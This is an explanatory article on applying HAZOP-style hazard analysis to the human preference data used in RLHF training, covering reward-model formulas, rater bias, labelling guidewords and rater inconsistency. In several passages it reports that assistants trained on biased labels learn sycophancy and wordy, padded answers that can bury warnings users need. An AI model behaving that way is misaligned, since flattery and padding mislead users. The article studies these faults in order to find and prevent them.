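# Hazard analysis of human preference data used in AI alignment training

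## How human judgements become training data, and what can go wrong with them

Hazard analysis is a methodical search for states of a system that could lead to harm, done before anything has gone wrong. Engineers use it on aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. Human preference data, which are records of people's judgements about which answer from an AI model is better, are a newer candidate for it. Companies train AI assistants on these records, so faults in them can carry over to the assistant.

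A preference label is a single record of a human judgement, usually a choice between two answers to the same prompt. The rater who gives it may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user of the product. Developers collect preference labels because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Before the method was applied to language, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. About an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which it is hard to write a scoring rule.

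### One prompt through the pipeline

The best documented case for language models is still InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made, from the hiring of raters to the finished model.

OpenAI began by hiring about 40 contractors through a screening test and giving them written guidance on what made one answer better than another. The guidance had to settle conflicts between criteria, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI put helpfulness first while collecting training data but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the final models, so the training labels and the final grades recorded somewhat different things.

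OpenAI then collected prompts, mostly from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. It removed near-duplicates and personal details and accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated these prompts with invented examples, including "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose the model writes two answers to this prompt. Answer A gives five concrete ideas in five lines. Answer B gives five vaguer ones, spread over several warm paragraphs. A rater marks A as better. The rater did not write the prompt and has to guess what its writer wanted, a limitation that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged.

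OpenAI showed each rater between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. It then pooled the pairs from some 33,000 prompts, which discarded information. The InstructGPT training formula has no term for who made a choice or why, and the strength of the choice is often lost too. Lambert notes that in early work at Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a win or loss.

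The preference-data pipeline runs from the instructions to the pooled dataset. To turn the dataset into behaviour, developers first train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the assistant towards answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its effect is large enough that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

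### From choices to scores, and from scores to behaviour

To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model predicts the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B by applying the logistic function to A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. The score difference equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability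 that a rater prefers A. If 70% of raters prefer A, the log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so a reward model that fits those raters has to score A about 0.85 points above B.

Training fits the reward model to one pair of answers at a time. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on his book, Lambert derives the loss that training minimises, −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). When the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the scores change little. When it scores the chosen answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the scores change a good deal. The formula treats every label as correct, so it can distinguish a careless choice from a sound one only by how well the choice fits with the others.

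The last step needs no raters. The assistant answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the assistant towards odd text that happens to score well, since the reward model has only ever learned from the kind of answers that raters compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

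score − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

The penalty grows as the assistant becomes more likely to give answers that the starting model would rarely have given, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty limits how far the assistant moves from the starting model but does not determine the direction. If the reward model gives extra points for length, the assistant can still drift towards longer answers, though less far.

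### Human labels in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human preference labels alone. For mathematics and code, they can often reward an answer based on a program that checks it against a known solution or runs it. Someone must still decide what else to reward, such as style or brevity, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that checkability "does not by itself determine what to reward or by how much". A second substitute is AI feedback, in which AI-generated judgements replace the human labels (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). A third is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preference judgements are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

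Price explains much of the shift from human to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs one to ten dollars or more, and an AI label less than a cent. AI feedback has become the default in much published work. Yet Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive moat, and that later studies get the best results by sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what proportions they use.

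Outsiders also know little about how the companies collect human labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) mentions workers on data platforms who help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in a paragraph otherwise about pay and working conditions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI add little about labelling. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the training text and feedback buttons among the sources of user data, but does not describe instructions, raters or checks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) refers to data that "OpenAI and our vendors create" and does not mention preference labels. Other developers' summaries also scored poorly in *Enforcement day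 is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), in which researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave mostly C grades for transparency and C-minus to D for usefulness, though their complaints concern web data and copyright more than raters.

The average company score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies.

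Some of the public information about preference data comes from people who have bought it. Lambert describes a six-week contract of around $500,000 with weekly deliveries, in which the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. He knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the collection methods. He writes in *Lecture 8* that the link from a company's instructions to its data to its model's behaviour remains largely unaudited.

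### Random error and systematic bias

Labels can be wrong in two ways that have very different effects. In the career prompt, for example, suppose that 70% of raters would prefer the concrete answer A after reading carefully.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, but one label in five flips at random because raters are tired or press the wrong key. A keeps 80% of its 70% and gains 20% of B's 30%, for a total of 56% + 6% = 62%. The gap between their scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half. Collecting more labels makes B less likely to come out ahead by chance. With 100 labels this would happen less than one time in a hundred, and with 1,000 practically never.

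Suppose instead that raters never press the wrong key but tend to favour longer answers, and that this lowers A's log-odds by 1 in every comparison because B is longer. (The 1 is an illustrative figure, not a measurement.) The log-odds fall from 0.85 to −0.15 and A's share falls to about 46%, so B is now preferred. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the same as adding one point to B's score for its length. Collecting more labels makes the problem worse. With 100 labels, A would still come out ahead about one time in five, but with 10,000 it would almost certainly lose, and the developer would have a large dataset that looks reliable but favours the wrong answer. This kind of error is called systematic bias, and it does not average out because it pushes results in one direction.

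Developers have long allowed for random errors. Christiano and colleagues built their reward model to include a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, this would turn a true 70% into an expected 68%. A constant like this can't correct a systematic bias, because the developer would first have to know the bias's direction and size.

The usual quality check, agreement between raters, does not help much either. Raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. But a shared bias can also make raters agree. In the example, two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time when both read carefully. If the pull of length were 2 instead of 1, A's share would drop to 24% and agreement would rise to 64%. Testing the reward model on labels from new raters has the same weakness if the new raters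 share the bias.

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the field that human data are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI labels are low-noise, high-bias. This may well be right as a comparison, but the bias in human data is not negligible. Lambert himself lists several biases that pass from human labels into models, including sycophancy (the tendency to endorse what the user already believes) and a preference for wordy answers.

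### A hazard at one remove

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, causes, consequences and safeguards. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, such as ice on a bridge. Freezing rain is its cause, and a car skidding into the barrier is its consequence. Grit and seat belts are both safeguards, but they act at different points, since grit removes the ice while a seat belt only reduces the harm from a crash.

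The same four terms fit the career prompt. The cause might be that the instructions never mention length and raters are paid by the number of pairs they finish. The hazard is a dataset in which raters tend to prefer the longer answer, whatever it contains. The consequence is an assistant that pads its answers, sometimes so much that a user misses a warning they needed to read. A safeguard could be an instruction about length, a count of how often raters prefer the longer answer, a correction during training, or a test of the finished assistant before release.

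A bad label has no effect until a model is trained on it. Even then, one bad label among tens of thousands hardly matters, so the hazard lies in the state of the data as a whole. Once a model has learned a bias from the data, however, the bias reaches every user of the assistant and no longer looks like a labelling fault. For example, if a sentence missing from the labelling instructions has led to a long-winded assistant, users see the long answers but nothing in them that points to the cause. Because the harm is delayed, there is a period between the first label and the first training run in which someone could find and repair the fault before it affects any user.

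In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) draw on system safety, the engineering field that studies accidents in software-controlled systems. They argue that technical choices about a model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe by themselves, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no method for inspecting a dataset. The process industries inspect their processes with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design step by step and asks how each step could depart from what its designers intended. Collecting preference data also involves steps, such as writing instructions, selecting prompts, recording annotators' choices and pooling them. Could a similar structured search find faults in these steps before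 the data is used for training?

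## How guidewords find hazards, and how the method came to be used on data

HAZOP grew out of an exercise at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In 1963 three people there met three days a week for four months to go through the plans for a phenol plant. They started with a technique called critical examination, looking for alternatives to each part of the design, but later switched to looking for deviations from what the designers intended. To look for deviations, a team needs a statement of what each part is supposed to do, called the design intent, and a list of ways things can turn out differently. The team doesn't need to know beforehand what an accident would look like.

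In 1974 the Institution of Chemical Engineers began to teach the method in a one-week course. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England had just killed 28 people, and the course was fully booked for the next few years. Engineers have since applied HAZOP to railways, medical devices, software and the data used to train machine-learning models.

### One row of a HAZOP

Under the international standard for the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, the organisers prepare for the analysis by defining the scope, assigning roles, gathering the design documents and choosing the guidewords. The team then examines the design, records what it finds and assigns the follow-up work.

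Practitioners recommend a team of at least five. The leader knows HAZOP well but comes from outside the design team, and a recorder writes down the team's conclusions. A designer explains how the process should work, while an operator and a maintenance engineer know how people actually run and repair it. The team divides the design into nodes, sections small enough to have a single clear intent. If a node is too large, people lose track of what could happen inside it, and if nodes are too small, the team spends its time on trivial, repetitive rows. A medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes about 40 meetings.

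Suppose that a reactor gives off heat and that cooling water runs through a jacket around it. One complete row of the team's worksheet might look like this (the plant and its figures are invented):

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-water line from the pump to the reactor jacket |
| Design intent | Deliver 40 cubic metres of water an hour at 20°C whenever the reactor is running |
| Property | Flow |
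| Guideword | NO |
| Deviation | No cooling water reaches the jacket |
| Causes | The pump loses power; a fitter leaves a valve closed after maintenance; debris blocks the strainer |
| Consequence | The reactor heats up, the reaction speeds up and gives off still more heat, and the vessel may burst |
| Existing safeguards | A high-temperature alarm; a relief valve on the reactor |
| Action | Fit a sensor that shuts off the chemical feed when the water stops (instrument engineer, before start-up) |

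The team arrives at "no flow" by joining a guideword to a property, before anyone has a cause in mind. It then looks for possible causes and consequences, and considers whether the existing safeguards are good enough. Here they may not be, because the alarm sounds only once the reactor has started to overheat. The proposed sensor would react as soon as the water stopped. As the UK Ministry of Defence describes the procedure, a team recommends further safeguards only where the consequences would harm the safe and efficient running of the plant, and many rows therefore end without an action.

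The team then tries the next guideword on the same property. The usual list has seven, and teams add a few more where time or order matters:

| Guideword | Meaning | Example in the cooling line |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intended result happens | No water flows |
| MORE | A quantity is higher than intended | The water is too hot |
| LESS | A quantity is lower than intended | Only half the intended water flows |
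| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens alongside the intended result | The water carries oil from a leaking pump |
| PART OF | Only some of the intended result happens | Water reaches only one side of the jacket |
| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Water runs back from the jacket into the supply |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens in place of the intended result | The line carries steam because someone connected the wrong hose |
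| EARLY, LATE | The right thing happens at the wrong time | Cooling starts ten minutes after the reaction |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Steps happen in the wrong order | The operator opens the chemical feed before starting the cooling |

Some combinations, such as a reversed temperature, are meaningless, and the team skips them. Even so, eleven guidewords and four properties give 44 combinations to consider for one node, and 440 for ten nodes. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) lists this combinatorial explosion among the method's weaknesses, along with its dependence on the skill of the analysts and on a well-defined boundary for the study. The same paper notes that there is no systematic way to adapt the guidewords to a new field. Analysts therefore have to choose them by judgement, and a poor choice can leave a whole class of hazards out of the discussion.

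### Checklists and component failures

A checklist is a quicker way to look for hazards than a set of guidewords. It lists faults that people have met before, as questions such as "Is there a standby pump?", and an engineer can work through it in an afternoon. But it is little help in finding a fault that nobody has yet written down. The guideword NO doesn't mention pumps, so a team using it will find the missing standby pump only if someone present knows about pumps. The team may also find a cause that is on nobody's list.

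The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guidance describes one method in between, a structured "what if" technique in which a team brainstorms with the help of a checklist and looks at the system as a whole, rather than item by item as in a HAZOP. The technique was designed as a more efficient alternative for cases that HAZOP does not suit. A finished HAZOP can supply the checklist for the next project.

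Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is also systematic, but it starts from the components. An analyst lists the ways the pump can fail (it seizes, leaks or runs slowly) and traces the effects of each failure up through the system. Both FMEA and HAZOP would find the seized pump. FMEA is more likely to miss the closed valve in the worksheet above, because the valve works properly but is in the wrong position. A careful FMEA team might well list "closed when it should be open" as a failure of the valve. A HAZOP team starts from the missing water and considers anything that could stop the flow, whether or not a part has broken.

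This difference matters for preference data because the labels can be skewed even when no component has failed. If the labelling instructions never mention length, a rater can follow them faithfully, the software can record every choice and the dataset can be complete, yet the labels may still favour long answers. Someone who applies the guideword MORE to the length of the preferred answers might at least raise the problem.

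For a related reason, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, chose HAZOP to list the hazards of computer vision. They preferred it to FMEA and to fault trees, which work back from a known accident to its causes, because it can be used on systems about which little is known at the start. They also considered the guidewords a source of inspiration that the other methods lacked.

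### From pipes to messages and images

Software has no temperature or pressure, and it is unclear what MORE should mean for a message that says "open the valve". John McDermid and David Pumfrey, at the University of York, dealt with this by treating each flow of information as a service that one part of a program provides to another. Their variant of HAZOP, called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), uses five guidewords. The command to open the valve can fail to arrive when it should (omission), arrive when it shouldn't (commission), come early, come late, or carry a wrong value, such as "open to 10%" when the reactor needs 100%. Aerospace engineers already used three similar prompts (not provided, provided when not intended, provided incorrectly), and the York list adds timing.

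The five York guidewords are quick to apply and suit a single command well, but they are less suited to a large collection of labels. "Wrong value" covers both random error and systematic bias, so a team that used only these guidewords would have to separate the two itself.

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel and colleagues applied guidewords to the image datasets on which developers test computer-vision programs. They built a general model of a vision system and went through it with guidewords to find visual hazards, meaning things in a scene that could mislead a program. Each entry in their list gives a location in the model, a guideword, a consequence and a risk. The list had more than 900 hazards when first published and has since grown to 1,469. Developers can use it to count how many of the hazards appear in a test dataset and see which conditions the dataset leaves untested.

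Zendel and colleagues then tested their list, which is unusual in this literature. They marked the hazards in two popular datasets for stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance from a pair of images, and ran six well-known programs on them. The programs did clearly worse at the marked hazards than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017) followed up with five datasets and nine programs. It reported that the images containing hazards tended to be the difficult ones, and it listed test cases that no dataset at the time covered.

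This is better evidence than a worked example, because the list was drawn up without using the programs. It supports the claim that the hazards are real, but it doesn't show whether guidewords were needed to find them, because there was no comparison group of vision experts who wrote a list without guidewords. The test would also be hard to repeat on preference data, which has nothing like the true distances that developers can use to measure a stereo program's error.

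### Losing a property of the data

The most general adaptation to data is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance*. The Club, a professional network of safety engineers, wrote it for any system in which bad data could hurt someone, from railway signalling to hospital scanners. Version 4.0, published in February 2026, lists 24 properties that data may need to have. The Club regards the loss of one of these properties as the typical hazard. Whether a property has been lost depends on the use, since data may be recent enough for one purpose and out of date for another.

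For each property, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) gave a set of guidewords in the preceding edition, version 3.7. Four of the properties show how the scheme works:

| Property | Meaning | Guidewords |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, insufficient |
| Traceability | People can link the data back to its source | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late, loss of sequence |
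| Fidelity | The data matches the real thing that it represents | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late |
| "Goldilocks" | There is neither too much data nor too little, and it arrives when needed | Too much, too little, too early, too late, loss, partial loss, incorrect, spurious |

In a chemical plant, a guideword applies to something physical, such as flow, and an instrument can usually detect the deviation. With data, it applies to a relation between the data and its purpose, so the method can be used on almost any dataset, but somebody has to decide the purpose before anyone can say that a property has been lost. The table also has odd gaps. For timeliness (being up to date), it lists only loss and partial loss, although it lists "too late" for many other properties.

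The Club's collection of accidents includes examples of such losses. In 2020, an Excel file cut off a set of Covid-19 test results after 65,536 records, which is a loss of completeness. The collection also includes a loss of fidelity involving a Qantas Boeing 737 in 2014. Default settings recorded children as adults, so the figures for the aircraft's weight and balance were wrong, and it exceeded its take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. The bias was systematic because each additional child increased the error in the total.

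A team could use the guidewords to find this kind of error, most naturally as "incorrect" fidelity, but no guideword refers to the direction of an error. The word "unbiased" is one of many terms in the lists of considerations that accompany integrity, accuracy and fidelity, so a team could overlook it.

A HAZOP can miss problems, although the UK Ministry of Defence claims in its guidance that the guidewords "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems". The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports that a team used the Club's own guidewords in a 2020 HAZOP, and the facilitator realised that the team had overlooked certain failures, including system overload. The team had also noted the rejection of bad data as a safeguard without considering what would happen if the rejection went on for a long time. A developer of a preference-data pipeline might make the same mistake by discarding labels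 from raters who often disagree with their colleagues, recording this as a quality check, and never checking which raters remain after six months.

The Club now treats the right amount of data as a separate property, partly because of incidents with too much or too little. Guideword lists tend to improve this way, as people add failures that earlier users missed. But the main evidence of benefit in the guidance is its collection of past accidents, which the Club says it chose arbitrarily. It analysed them afterwards, when it was already clear what to look for.

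### Labelling as a step that can go wrong

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) is the closest work to a HAZOP of preference data. It analyses an underwater vehicle that navigates to a dock on its own. A camera sends images to an object-detection model, and the vehicle plans its path from the model's output. An ordinary HAZOP of this system could identify misclassification as a cause of a crash, but would not explain why the model misclassifies, because the vehicle's workflow does not show how the model was trained.

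Qi and colleagues ran the analysis at three levels: the whole vehicle, the steps in developing the model, and the model's internal layers. Labelling is a node at the middle level, alongside data collection and preprocessing. They redefined some standard guidewords, so that MORE and LESS refer to the amount of data, and added five new ones. WRONG, INVALID and INCOMPLETE describe faulty settings or values, PERTURBED covers data that an attacker has altered, and INCAPABLE means that part of the data cannot be labelled.

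They call a deviation in the development steps a latent hazard, because it cannot cause an accident until it has worked its way into the vehicle. The labelling node has two:

| Deviation | Cause | Latent hazard | Suggested mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | People make mistakes when labelling | Low prediction accuracy | Check labels against the ground truth; require a minimum reliability for critical objects |
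| Incapable label | The data itself is incomplete | Low prediction accuracy | The same |

The structure carries over to preference data rather well. INCAPABLE, for example, would fit a rater who knows nothing about tax but must choose between two answers about tax law. The contents of the rows carry over less well. An image either shows a dock or it doesn't, so labels can be checked against a ground truth, and a model trained on wrong labels will turn out to be inaccurate. But a reward model can predict the choices of raters who share a bias very accurately, so an analyst who relied on low accuracy as the sign of a problem would miss the bias.

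Qi and colleagues also tried to connect the levels. If the same guideword appears at two levels, as "no" does in "no localisation" at the lower level and "no action" at the upper one, the team should consider whether one deviation causes the other. They acknowledge that experts may describe the same cause in different words, in which case this matching does not work. They also sketch a network that links causes to hazards with probabilities, but the probabilities are only illustrative. Their evidence is a single worked case, and they did not compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP or any other method.

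*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, but has no separate step for labelling. Noisy labels appear only in a healthcare example under data cleaning. The method was developed mostly at Torc Robotics, an autonomous vehicle company, and adapts a form of FMEA that manufacturers use on their production processes. It also borrows the guidewords "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" as prompts for how a step can fail. A team then scores each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first.

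The detection score is useful for preference data because multiplying by it moves hidden faults up the list. Suppose, on the usual scale of 1 to 10, that a crash in the labelling software rates 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 1 for detection, because everyone notices it at once. A shared bias towards length might rate 5, 8 and 9, because the raters agree with one another and the data passes the ordinary checks. The products are 28 and 360. These scores are invented, and real ones would also be matters of judgement. Schmitt and colleagues supply a template with failures and remedies already filled in and suggest using it as a checklist, but a checklist can miss failures that aren't on it. They leave demonstrating the method's benefits to future work.

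Carter, Chan and colleagues, who work on airworthiness for the US Army, argue in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023) that hazard analysis should come before data collection, because correcting a dataset later is expensive. Analysts would start with the aircraft's known hazards, work out which features of the data matter most for safety, and focus collection on those. If gaps remain, the developer can fill them with synthetic data, add a safeguard elsewhere in the system, or report them to the certifying authority. For preference data, this would mean examining the labelling instructions before hiring the raters, when a missing sentence about response length is still easy to add.

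Carter and colleagues give FMEA as an example of a suitable technique, but they illustrate it with a table from CV-HAZOP. The two methods are apparently less distinct in practice than textbooks suggest. Their paper is a proposal and includes no trial.

ISO/PAS 8800, a standards document on the safety of AI in road vehicles, recommends a safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to do this. They recommend HAZOP for the requirements and design, where it can expose labelling errors and gaps in coverage (such as no pedestrians at night), but note that it is laborious, gives no numbers and depends on expert judgement. They place FMEA later, in design and implementation, and warn that it may miss interactions between failures. The other two methods are fault trees and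 system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions across a whole system.

Their worked case checks a dataset against requirements already written, such as a minimum of 10,000 images, all of them annotated, so it does not test HAZOP. A dataset of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotations fails. The check is sensible, but it would pass 11,000 images all annotated with the same mistake. The guidewords are meant to help people realise that a requirement is missing, which is the hard part for both images and preference labels.

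### Expectations in place of a specification

Most of these adaptations change the guidewords but keep the idea of a design intent. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) changes the intent as well. In the ethical version of its method, part of a family called X-HAZOP, a deviation is a departure from what the user expects, so a robot can meet its specification and still deviate. For example, the team might ask what would happen if a robot had LESS autonomy, or acted EARLIER, than its user expects.

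Menon and Rainer tried this in a workshop on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. The five participants had backgrounds that included ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis. They ran out of time before using all the guidewords, but they named several hazards that do not appear in the usual lists, including erosion of the user's confidence, which came up under the guideword MORE. Participants thought they would not have found some of the hazards without the method, and they valued the discussion that followed the guidewords more than the guidewords themselves. But no comparison group worked without guidewords, and five people with such varied backgrounds might have found many hazards on their own. Menon and Rainer present the workshop as a proof of concept and leave validation for later.

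None of these adaptations has had a controlled test. CV-HAZOP comes closest, but it concerns images. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a HAZOP of preference data. Such an analysis could borrow labelling as a node from Qi and colleagues, fidelity as a property from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and the early timing from Carter and colleagues, but it could not borrow the design intent. The cooling line has to deliver 40 cubic metres of water an hour, which anyone can check with a flow meter. For the label on the two answers about regaining enthusiasm for a career, a team would first have to settle whether the rater should record a personal preference, a guess at what the prompt's writer wanted, or a judgement of which answer is better by the company's criteria. The same label could be correct on one of these readings and a deviation on another.

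## What a preference label is meant to record

Statements of the purpose of preference data tend to be vague. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a preference dataset should capture human judgements about which outputs are "better, more helpful and harmless", and such judgements are inherently subjective. This is a fair description of the practice, but a HAZOP team could hardly use it as a design intent because it does not specify whose idea of "better" the rater should apply.

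### Three jobs a rater might be doing

The answer depends on why the developer asks other people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every case. They should choose what the developer would have chosen, and a developer who disagrees with a label can overrule it.

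Under the evidence model, raters know something the developer doesn't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. A developer who ignores their labels loses that information.

On the authority model, raters have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature": their decisions give the developer a reason to act because of who made them, whether or not the decisions are correct. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to accept their decisions.

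Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Answer A is blunt: no, the two together can cause serious bleeding, so ask a pharmacist for something else. Answer B sympathises about the back, mentions that the combination may carry some risk and suggests talking to a doctor at some point. The developer's guidelines tell raters to prefer a gentle tone in medical answers. A rater reads both and prefers A. (The case is invented.)

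| Model | What the label should record | The choice of A | What would count as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would choose | An error, since the guidelines favour B | Any departure from the developer's judgement |
| Evidence about a fact | Which answer describes the risk more accurately | Correct | The rater misunderstands the medicine |
| Evidence about a community | Which answer most patients would want | Correct if most patients want a plain warning | The raters are unlike the patients, or misjudge them |
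| Authority | What the panel decides | Valid, whatever the guidelines recommend | The panel is unrepresentative, or the software saves the wrong choice |

Even on the extension model, the rater may have departed from the guideline and still done what the developer wanted. The developer may want medical answers to be accurate above all and may have written the guideline about tone without thinking of a case like this.

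What the labels are meant to record also changes the meaning of ordinary quality checks. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it compared their labels with its researchers' own and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. This is a safeguard if the raters are there to extend the researchers' judgement, but a cause of trouble if they are there to represent the public, because it screens out people for having independent views. A HAZOP team that considered "agreement with the developer" would worry about LESS of it in the first case and MORE of it in the second. Similarly, agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of quality when they are all trying to establish the same fact, but there is no reason to expect it from a survey of a divided public.

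Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its makers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter raters by agreement. Coyne classifies this work as evidence. That classification is less secure, because letting people decide what a word means looks a lot like authority, although Anthropic did not recruit a representative panel.

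Neither company kept strictly to one model. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, which suggests that it wanted their knowledge as well as their obedience. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with the raters, which diluted the raters' independent judgement. Coyne complains more generally that instructions rarely tell raters which job they have. A rater told to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, personal conviction or a guess at public opinion, and the pooled dataset will then contain some of each. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often disagree, but has not tested the idea.

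Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities. He would use the evidence model for factual accuracy (his example is medication dosage), extension for style, community evidence for offensiveness, and authority for politically controversial questions. The warfarin case involves both accuracy and style. With separate labels, the same rater could mark A as more accurate and B as closer to the house tone, and neither label would be a mistake. Somebody would still have to decide how much more accuracy should count than tone, and he acknowledges that his proposal leaves this open.

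### Whether there is a preference to record

All three models assume that the rater has formed a judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that this is always true. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which began with the finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

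Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types and illustrate them with examples from PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the answers. Participants used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software saved a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). The instructions told them that there were "no right or wrong answers" (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). A score therefore can't be wrong by a guideline's standard, but participants can still contradict themselves.

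| Type | What lies behind the response | Example: one person's scores for the same answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person responds because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully; interpret with caution |
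| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | An "answer" that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

A HAZOP team could easily miss a non-attitude, where an annotator has no preference but records a label anyway. The guideword NO, applied to the label, suggests a missing record. To catch a non-attitude, the team would have to apply NO to the judgement behind the label.

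The harm a non-attitude does depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Choosing at random adds only random error, but choosing by something irrelevant, such as which answer is longer, adds a systematic bias. Constructed preferences can be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer could defensibly train on (a score gap of 1.10 under the Bradley-Terry formula). They object to treating this person the same as someone with no preference or someone whose choice changes with the wording.

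### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. They applied the same method to *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate, by their own values, how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. There, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

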